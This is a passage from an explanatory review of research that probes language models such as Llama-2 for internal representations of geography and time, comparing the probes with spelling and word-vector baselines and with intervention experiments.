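| Artworks | Decade | 0.147 / 0.158 | 0.105 / 0.122 |
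| Headlines | Year | 0.258 / 0.264 | 0.182 / 0.200 |

When a country is left out of the probe's training data, the error for world places more than doubles but stays far below 0.5. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the training data, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the network has learned spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert these into degrees. They concede that broader yes-or-no features could produce the same result. For example, a feature for "Scandinavian" would let a probe trained on Sweden and Norway place Denmark.

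Spelling would help in the same way. With Denmark left out, a predictor based on character sequences could still learn from Swedish and Norwegian names, and it would place similar Danish names near them. A country holdout therefore excludes only clues unique to that country. Gurnee and Tegmark did not run a spelling baseline on the same holdouts, so it is unclear how far below 0.5 spelling alone would get.

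Barenholtz held out whole continents and reached a much more negative conclusion. He pooled the predictions for all five continents and computed a single R². For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.89 for both coordinates under a random split to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than always guessing the mean. GloVe word vectors scored even lower, at −0.52 and −0.89.

Two differences in method account for much of the disagreement. One is the size of the gap in the training data. When a single country is left out, it usually has neighbours on several sides, so the probe can interpolate. When the Americas are left out, almost every training place lies east of about 25° west, so the probe has to extrapolate. Its median longitude error for places in the Americas was 152.5 degrees. That error would move a place at 90° west to 62° east, near the Iran-Pakistan border.

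The metrics also differ. R² uses squared errors, so misses of this size dominate it, and American places make up 31% of the items. Proximity error depends only on how many other predictions are closer to the true location. If a French town is predicted to be in Poland, the predictions for most of the world's places are still farther from the town's true location, so its error is low.

Barenholtz's results for single continents are more mixed than the pooled score. Llama-2-7B had a median error of 6.5 degrees for Asian latitudes, against 12.0 for GloVe, and 16.9 degrees for African longitudes, against 32.9. But it did worse than GloVe for American latitudes, with 26.6 degrees against 19.1. A failure to extrapolate also doesn't prove that a network lacks a map, because if the network arranges places on a curved surface, a linear probe fitted to one side may make large errors on the other.

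Barenholtz divided the historical figures' years of death into five blocks with about the same number of people in each. Llama-2-7B's median error was 509 years on the earliest block, which runs from 935 BC to AD 1150. On the three middle blocks, which have training data from both earlier and later years, it was between 97 and 133 years, close to the 101 years for a random split. This agrees with Gurnee and Tegmark's result for single centuries. The pooled R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, but −0.11 for GloVe and −0.16 for Word2Vec. Because every predictor had the same gaps in its training data, this comparison is better evidence than a holdout score alone. It suggests that the networks' information about period generalizes to unseen periods somewhat better than averaged word associations do.

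### Subtracting part of the activations

Barenholtz also examined what the activations and the simpler predictors have in common. He fitted a linear map from the static word vectors of the training names to Llama-2-7B's activations, subtracted its predictions from all the activations, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. In a second analysis, he subtracted the part of the activations that a linear map could predict from a place's country or a person's century of death. The table also gives the correlation between predicted and true values within a country or century.

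| Removed from Llama-2-7B's activations | R², latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Within-country correlation, latitude / longitude | Within-century correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Part predictable from static vectors | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.33 | – | – |
| Part predictable from country or century | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.13 |
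| Country or century, then static vectors | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Country or century, then random directions | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.13 |

The static vectors accounted for at most a third of the variance in the activations but for most of the probe's performance. The amount of variance removed does not explain the drop in performance, because subtracting random directions with the same share of the variance hardly changed the score, and neither did repeating the procedure with each name's static vector assigned to a different name.

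Both kinds of vector distinguish French places from Japanese ones, so subtracting one from the other removes that distinction, however the network learned it. An overlap like this therefore doesn't show that the network locates places by word association, which is why Barenholtz ran the second analysis.

An R² of 0.01 or less after removing country follows almost entirely from the arithmetic. Once the subtraction has given every country the same average activation, a linear probe can predict only differences within countries, which make up 4% of the variance in latitude. Even a network with a perfect map would have scored only about 0.04 for latitude, and the maximum for year of death is 0.004.

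The within-country correlations rose from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53, since the new probe no longer had to use its weights to tell countries apart. The activations therefore contain more information about positions inside a country than a probe trained on the whole world extracts. Removing the static word vectors as well left correlations of 0.46 and 0.39, so these vectors can account for only part of this ordering, at least linearly. Almost no correlation remained within centuries.

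Replacing the static vectors with token counts or character runs would make the same procedure a direct test of spelling. This would be especially useful for the ordering within countries, because a state name such as "Iowa" in the string reveals part of that ordering. Barenholtz did not try this version.

### Vectors for places instead of names

A static word vector for "Calgary" is the same for the Canadian city and the Scottish hamlet. Wikipedia2Vec, a set of vectors trained on English Wikipedia, avoids this by giving each article its own vector. Each article's vector is trained to predict both the words around links to that article and the other articles connected with it. Barenholtz fitted probes to these entity vectors and, as a control, to Wikipedia2Vec's ordinary word vectors averaged over each name.

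| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, words in the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

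Wikipedia2Vec's word and entity vectors come from the same text and training, so the gain in latitude from 0.61 to 0.79 shows how much it helps to know which place a name refers to. That gain did not require a network to process the name. For year of death, the entity vectors score higher than Pythia-2.8B and so close to Llama-2-7B that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The comparison favors the entity vectors because Barenholtz supplied the identity of each place or person, while a language model has to work it out from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place data, and exist for only 89% of the places and 63% of the people. Barenholtz calls the vectors an existence proof that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance once the place or person is known.

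On places, Pythia-2.8B and the entity vectors have nearly equal R² scores, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large, so its worst predictions must be further off. Barenholtz's result thus weakens the claim that a high R² requires a map, but word associations of this kind don't match the language models' precision.

The success of entity vectors also doesn't settle whether Llama-2 relies on spelling. These vectors contain no information about letters, so their success shows that a predictor can work without it. Llama-2 may still use spelling for places it has little information about.

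### Conflict items

The most direct test would use names whose spelling points to the wrong place. Baton Rouge and Des Moines look French but are American, and a predictor trained on character sequences should pull both towards France. Godey and colleagues mention the Swiss town of Fully because a count of its name in training text would mostly capture the English adverb, and an averaged word vector has the same problem. Names can also suggest the wrong period, as with the Kentucky politician Cassius Marcellus Clay, who had two Roman names but died in 1903.

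One way to score such a test is to measure how far the probe's prediction p has moved from the spelling baseline's prediction s towards the true position t:

c = (p − s)·(t − s) / ‖t − s‖²

A score of 0 means that the probe's prediction matches the value suggested by the spelling, and a score of 1 means that it matches the true value. In the earlier worked example, the name endings suggested a latitude of 51.5° north for Birmingham, Alabama, whose true latitude is 33.5°. A probe that predicted 36° would score 0.86, but a predictor that gave every place on earth a latitude of 40° would still score 0.64 without any information about the place. A fair test would need items whose true values differ from the spelling's suggestion in several directions, and ordinary names from the same areas for comparison.

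The strings must also contain only the place name, because adding a state name would let a bag-of-tokens predictor correct for the misleading ending too. Unique names with a foreign spelling are therefore the easiest choice.

Barenholtz recommends testing items whose true location or date conflicts with what their names suggest, but did not run such a test. The closest existing test is LAMA-UHN, which filtered out questions that BERT could answer from the name. It scored BERT's answers and didn't use probes.

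### Separate endings and invented names

Another test keeps a clue out of the probe's training data. A researcher could remove every name ending in "-ham", fit the probe to the rest, and then test it on Nottingham. A predictor that scores whole endings would have learned nothing about "-ham". If the probe still put Nottingham in England, the network itself must have connected the name with English places, through either its ending or knowledge of the town.

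Gurnee and Tegmark's split by creator already works like this for artworks, so the wide gap there between the spelling floor and the probe is informative. There appears to be no split by tokens or endings for place names and headlines.

Invented names give the network only the spelling to work with. No text describes Zwinglikon, so if a probe places it near Zürich, the prediction is based on the letters. The difference in accuracy between a region's real names and invented names modelled on them would then estimate how much knowledge of the real places contributes.

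To separate knowledge from reasoning, *SynthWorlds* (2025) has a language model rename entities and instructs it to avoid anything that exists in the real world. It uses a second prompt to get names that contain the names of connected entities, in the way that many universities are named after their city. This makes the invented world more realistic, but in a probing dataset it would bring back the kind of clue that "Brooklyn" gives in a school's name.

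*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) removes spelling cues by training networks on geometry problems about 5,075 real cities, each identified by a random number between 0 and 9,999. Since the numbers are arbitrary, any position a probe recovers for a new city must come from the network's training. The study also includes 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, around 35° north and 35° west, which are left out of the first round of training to test how well the networks generalise.

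*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) uses the same kind of city world to test whether a correct map helps a network. Adding each city's true coordinates to the activations raised generalisation in a later round of training from 0.17 to 0.90. With shuffled coordinates, each city still had its own consistent vector, but for the wrong place, and generalisation stayed at 0.17. These experiments show that a network can benefit from real geometry when names give no clue to location, but they can't show how much a model trained on ordinary text relies on names that do give such clues.

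### What activations add to the tokens

Subtracting a baseline's R² from a probe's, as Garg does, assumes that the two succeed on the same part of the variance. Suppose that token counts explain half the variance in longitude, the half between continents, and activations explain the other half. Both score 0.5 and the difference is zero, although the two together would predict perfectly. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with this by measuring what a representation adds once the predictor already has the baseline. For a regression, the equivalent is

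gain = R²(tokens and activations) − R²(tokens)

Applying the method to grammar, with word vectors as the baseline, showed that properties such as part of speech are accessible in deeper layers than ordinary probing had suggested.

Adding GloVe's static word vectors to Llama-2-7B's activations hardly raises the score, so the gain over GloVe is Llama-2-7B's lead of 0.41 for latitude and 0.28 for year of death.

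The gain over tokens or character runs is still unknown, but Garg's floors set a minimum for it. Overfitting aside, combining two sets of features can't do worse than using the better set alone. The activations of Llama-2-7B must therefore add at least 0.27 to spelling for world places and 0.11 for headlines. For New York, the minimum is zero because spelling beats the probe, so only the combined regression could show whether the activations add anything to spelling.

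### Changing activations while the network runs

All the tests so far concern what a probe can read. Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. In layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, they found one whose activation correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. They gave the network prompts about a song, a film and a book that ended in "was written in 19", held the neuron at a series of fixed values, and recorded the probabilities of the next digit. Changing this neuron could change the predicted decade in all three cases. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons in the layer.

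When they instead set the neuron to zero and ran the network on Wikipedia text, the effects looked less specific to dates. Only two of the ten predictions that worsened most were digits of a year. Most of the others were words in titles, such as the next word in the name of a band's third album. Similarly, setting one of the "space neurons" to zero mainly worsened predictions about climate, especially the codes of the Köppen climate classification.

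Modell steered the same network along a curve instead of a single neuron. He fitted the curve to the activations for artworks, so that each point on it corresponds to a year, and added the vector for a chosen year at the last token of a title. For 1,400 works, he measured the probability that the network would answer with a date within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. It hardly reduced the network's tendency to answer with a year, except for targets in the 1950s.

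Birth years behave similarly. When Emneby and colleagues copied values from one person to another using the ridge probe's direction, the error fell from 13.7 to 7.1 squared decades. A direction trained only to maximise the effect of such copying lowered it to 6.4. The ridge probe's direction was therefore almost as effective as the best single direction, but neither gave full control of the answer.

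For places, *More than Correlation* moved activations in GPT-Neo towards or away from a city's true coordinates, then asked the model which country the city was in. Moving them towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by 0.0018, while moving them away lowered it by 0.496, to nearly zero. The study suggests that the gain was small because the model was already close to its best performance.

The large drop may have a cause unrelated to geography. The method takes 80 steps along the gradient of the probe's error. Steps towards the true location get smaller as the error shrinks, but steps away from it can keep growing and push the activation to values that never occur naturally, which could break the prediction. A smaller effect, found with a separate classifier that predicted the country from the network's last layer, is more convincing. Moving Tokyo's activation towards Buenos Aires raised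 the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Asian countries, though not by enough to change the answer.

The philosophical paper *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that this experiment tested only the correspondence with the real map. Comparing it with a scrambled map, like the shuffled coordinates in the city world, would show whether the true geometry matters or any large disturbance has the same effect.

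Interventions can show that a network uses a direction, but not where the value along it came from. A network can encode a number without using it, so *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) tested whether larger changes to an activation led to larger changes in the answer. But the value itself could still come from a surface cue. For example, Stephen King's name alone could set the time neuron to the 1980s, and the network would use that value just as it would use the date of the novel *It*.

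### Correlation or model?

Gurnee and Tegmark's broader case rests partly on scores rising with depth and scale. The letters in a name are the same at every layer and for every network, so they alone can't explain the rise. Some of the rise comes from gathering the name's tokens at the last position, but averaging the input embeddings over the whole name does not close the gap. Larger networks could also make better use of the same clues, and the published scores don't rule that out for New York. That explanation is less plausible for the 70B model's headline score of 0.746, which is 0.30 above the spelling floor.

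Gurnee and Tegmark also argue from how prominent the information is in the activations. They reduced the activations to their largest directions of variation and refitted the probes. With only a few directions, the probes put places and dates in roughly the right order, though a high R² required many more directions. They infer that the network represents space and time explicitly, in a coordinate system of its own. However, language and nationality probably also vary a great deal across names, and either could be enough to put places in rough order.

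Soon after the paper appeared, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that a correlation with location does not amount to a map. Sentences about Texas mention both Dallas and Austin, and researchers had recovered rough geography from such patterns since at least 2009. Marcus also noted that the published map puts many American cities in the Atlantic.

The computer scientist Ernie Davis, whom Marcus quotes, proposed asking the model how far one of the cities placed in the ocean is from a correctly placed city. If the model uses the map, its answer should be wrong by a matching amount, and Davis would bet heavily that it isn't. The test is a good idea, but the misplaced positions are the probe's predictions, and the network may have the right ones. A ridge probe pulls its predictions towards the average of the training data, which for American cities means eastwards, out to sea. A stronger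 test would move Tokyo's activation towards Buenos Aires and then ask the model about distances, climate and language. None of the interventions described above went that far.

Davis also objected that the probe treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no connection between the ends. This results from using longitude as the label. *There is a globe in your LLM* instead used three-dimensional coordinates, in which the two sides of the date line meet. For places whose country the model could name, the average error was 535 miles, measured straight through the earth.

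Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, undermine the choice between statistics and a map. They assume that how often two place names appear together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the distance between the places:

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

For evenly spaced places, word vectors learned from such counts vary in waves across the map. The longest waves distinguish one side of the map from the other, and shorter ones add detail. A linear probe can approximate latitude or longitude with a weighted sum of these waves, much as a Fourier series approximates a straight line, and its error shrinks as it uses more of them. Karkada and colleagues found similar patterns for US states in word vectors and in large language models.

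The months still formed a circle in the right order after researchers erased every count of two months appearing together in Wikipedia, because words like "ski" appear with December more than with August. If the same holds for places, dismissing a language model's map as "correlation" is a weak objection, since the correlations themselves have the shape of a map. The writer Gwern, in a comment on *There is a globe in your LLM*, noted that the argument can run in either direction. Word vectors may show that the language model's map is nothing special, or they may contain a modest world model themselves.

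Karkada and colleagues treat each name as a unit, and the waves come from the words that appear with it in text, so their result does not show that using spelling counts as knowledge. But surface cues can be defended in a similar way. Names ending in "-ac" cluster in south-western France, and someone who knows this knows a fact about geography. On this view, a network that uses the ending to place Bergerac has shown geographic knowledge, and it is unfair to call the clue superficial.

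The argument is right that "-ac" names carry information about location, but it doesn't establish whether the network or the probe has learned the link. A regression on character runs learns where "-ac" names lie from labelled examples such as Cognac and Aurillac. If the network merely gives all "-ac" names similar activations, the probe can learn their location from the same examples, even if the network doesn't connect them with a region. Leaving every "-ac" name out of the probe's training data would distinguish the two cases. If the probe still placed Bergerac in the south-west, the network itself would have to connect the name with that region.

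Even if this defence is right, the network may contain no information specific to Bergerac. If it uses only the ending, it would place an invented town ending in -ac just as readily, and it would place Carnac, which is in Brittany, in the wrong part of France.
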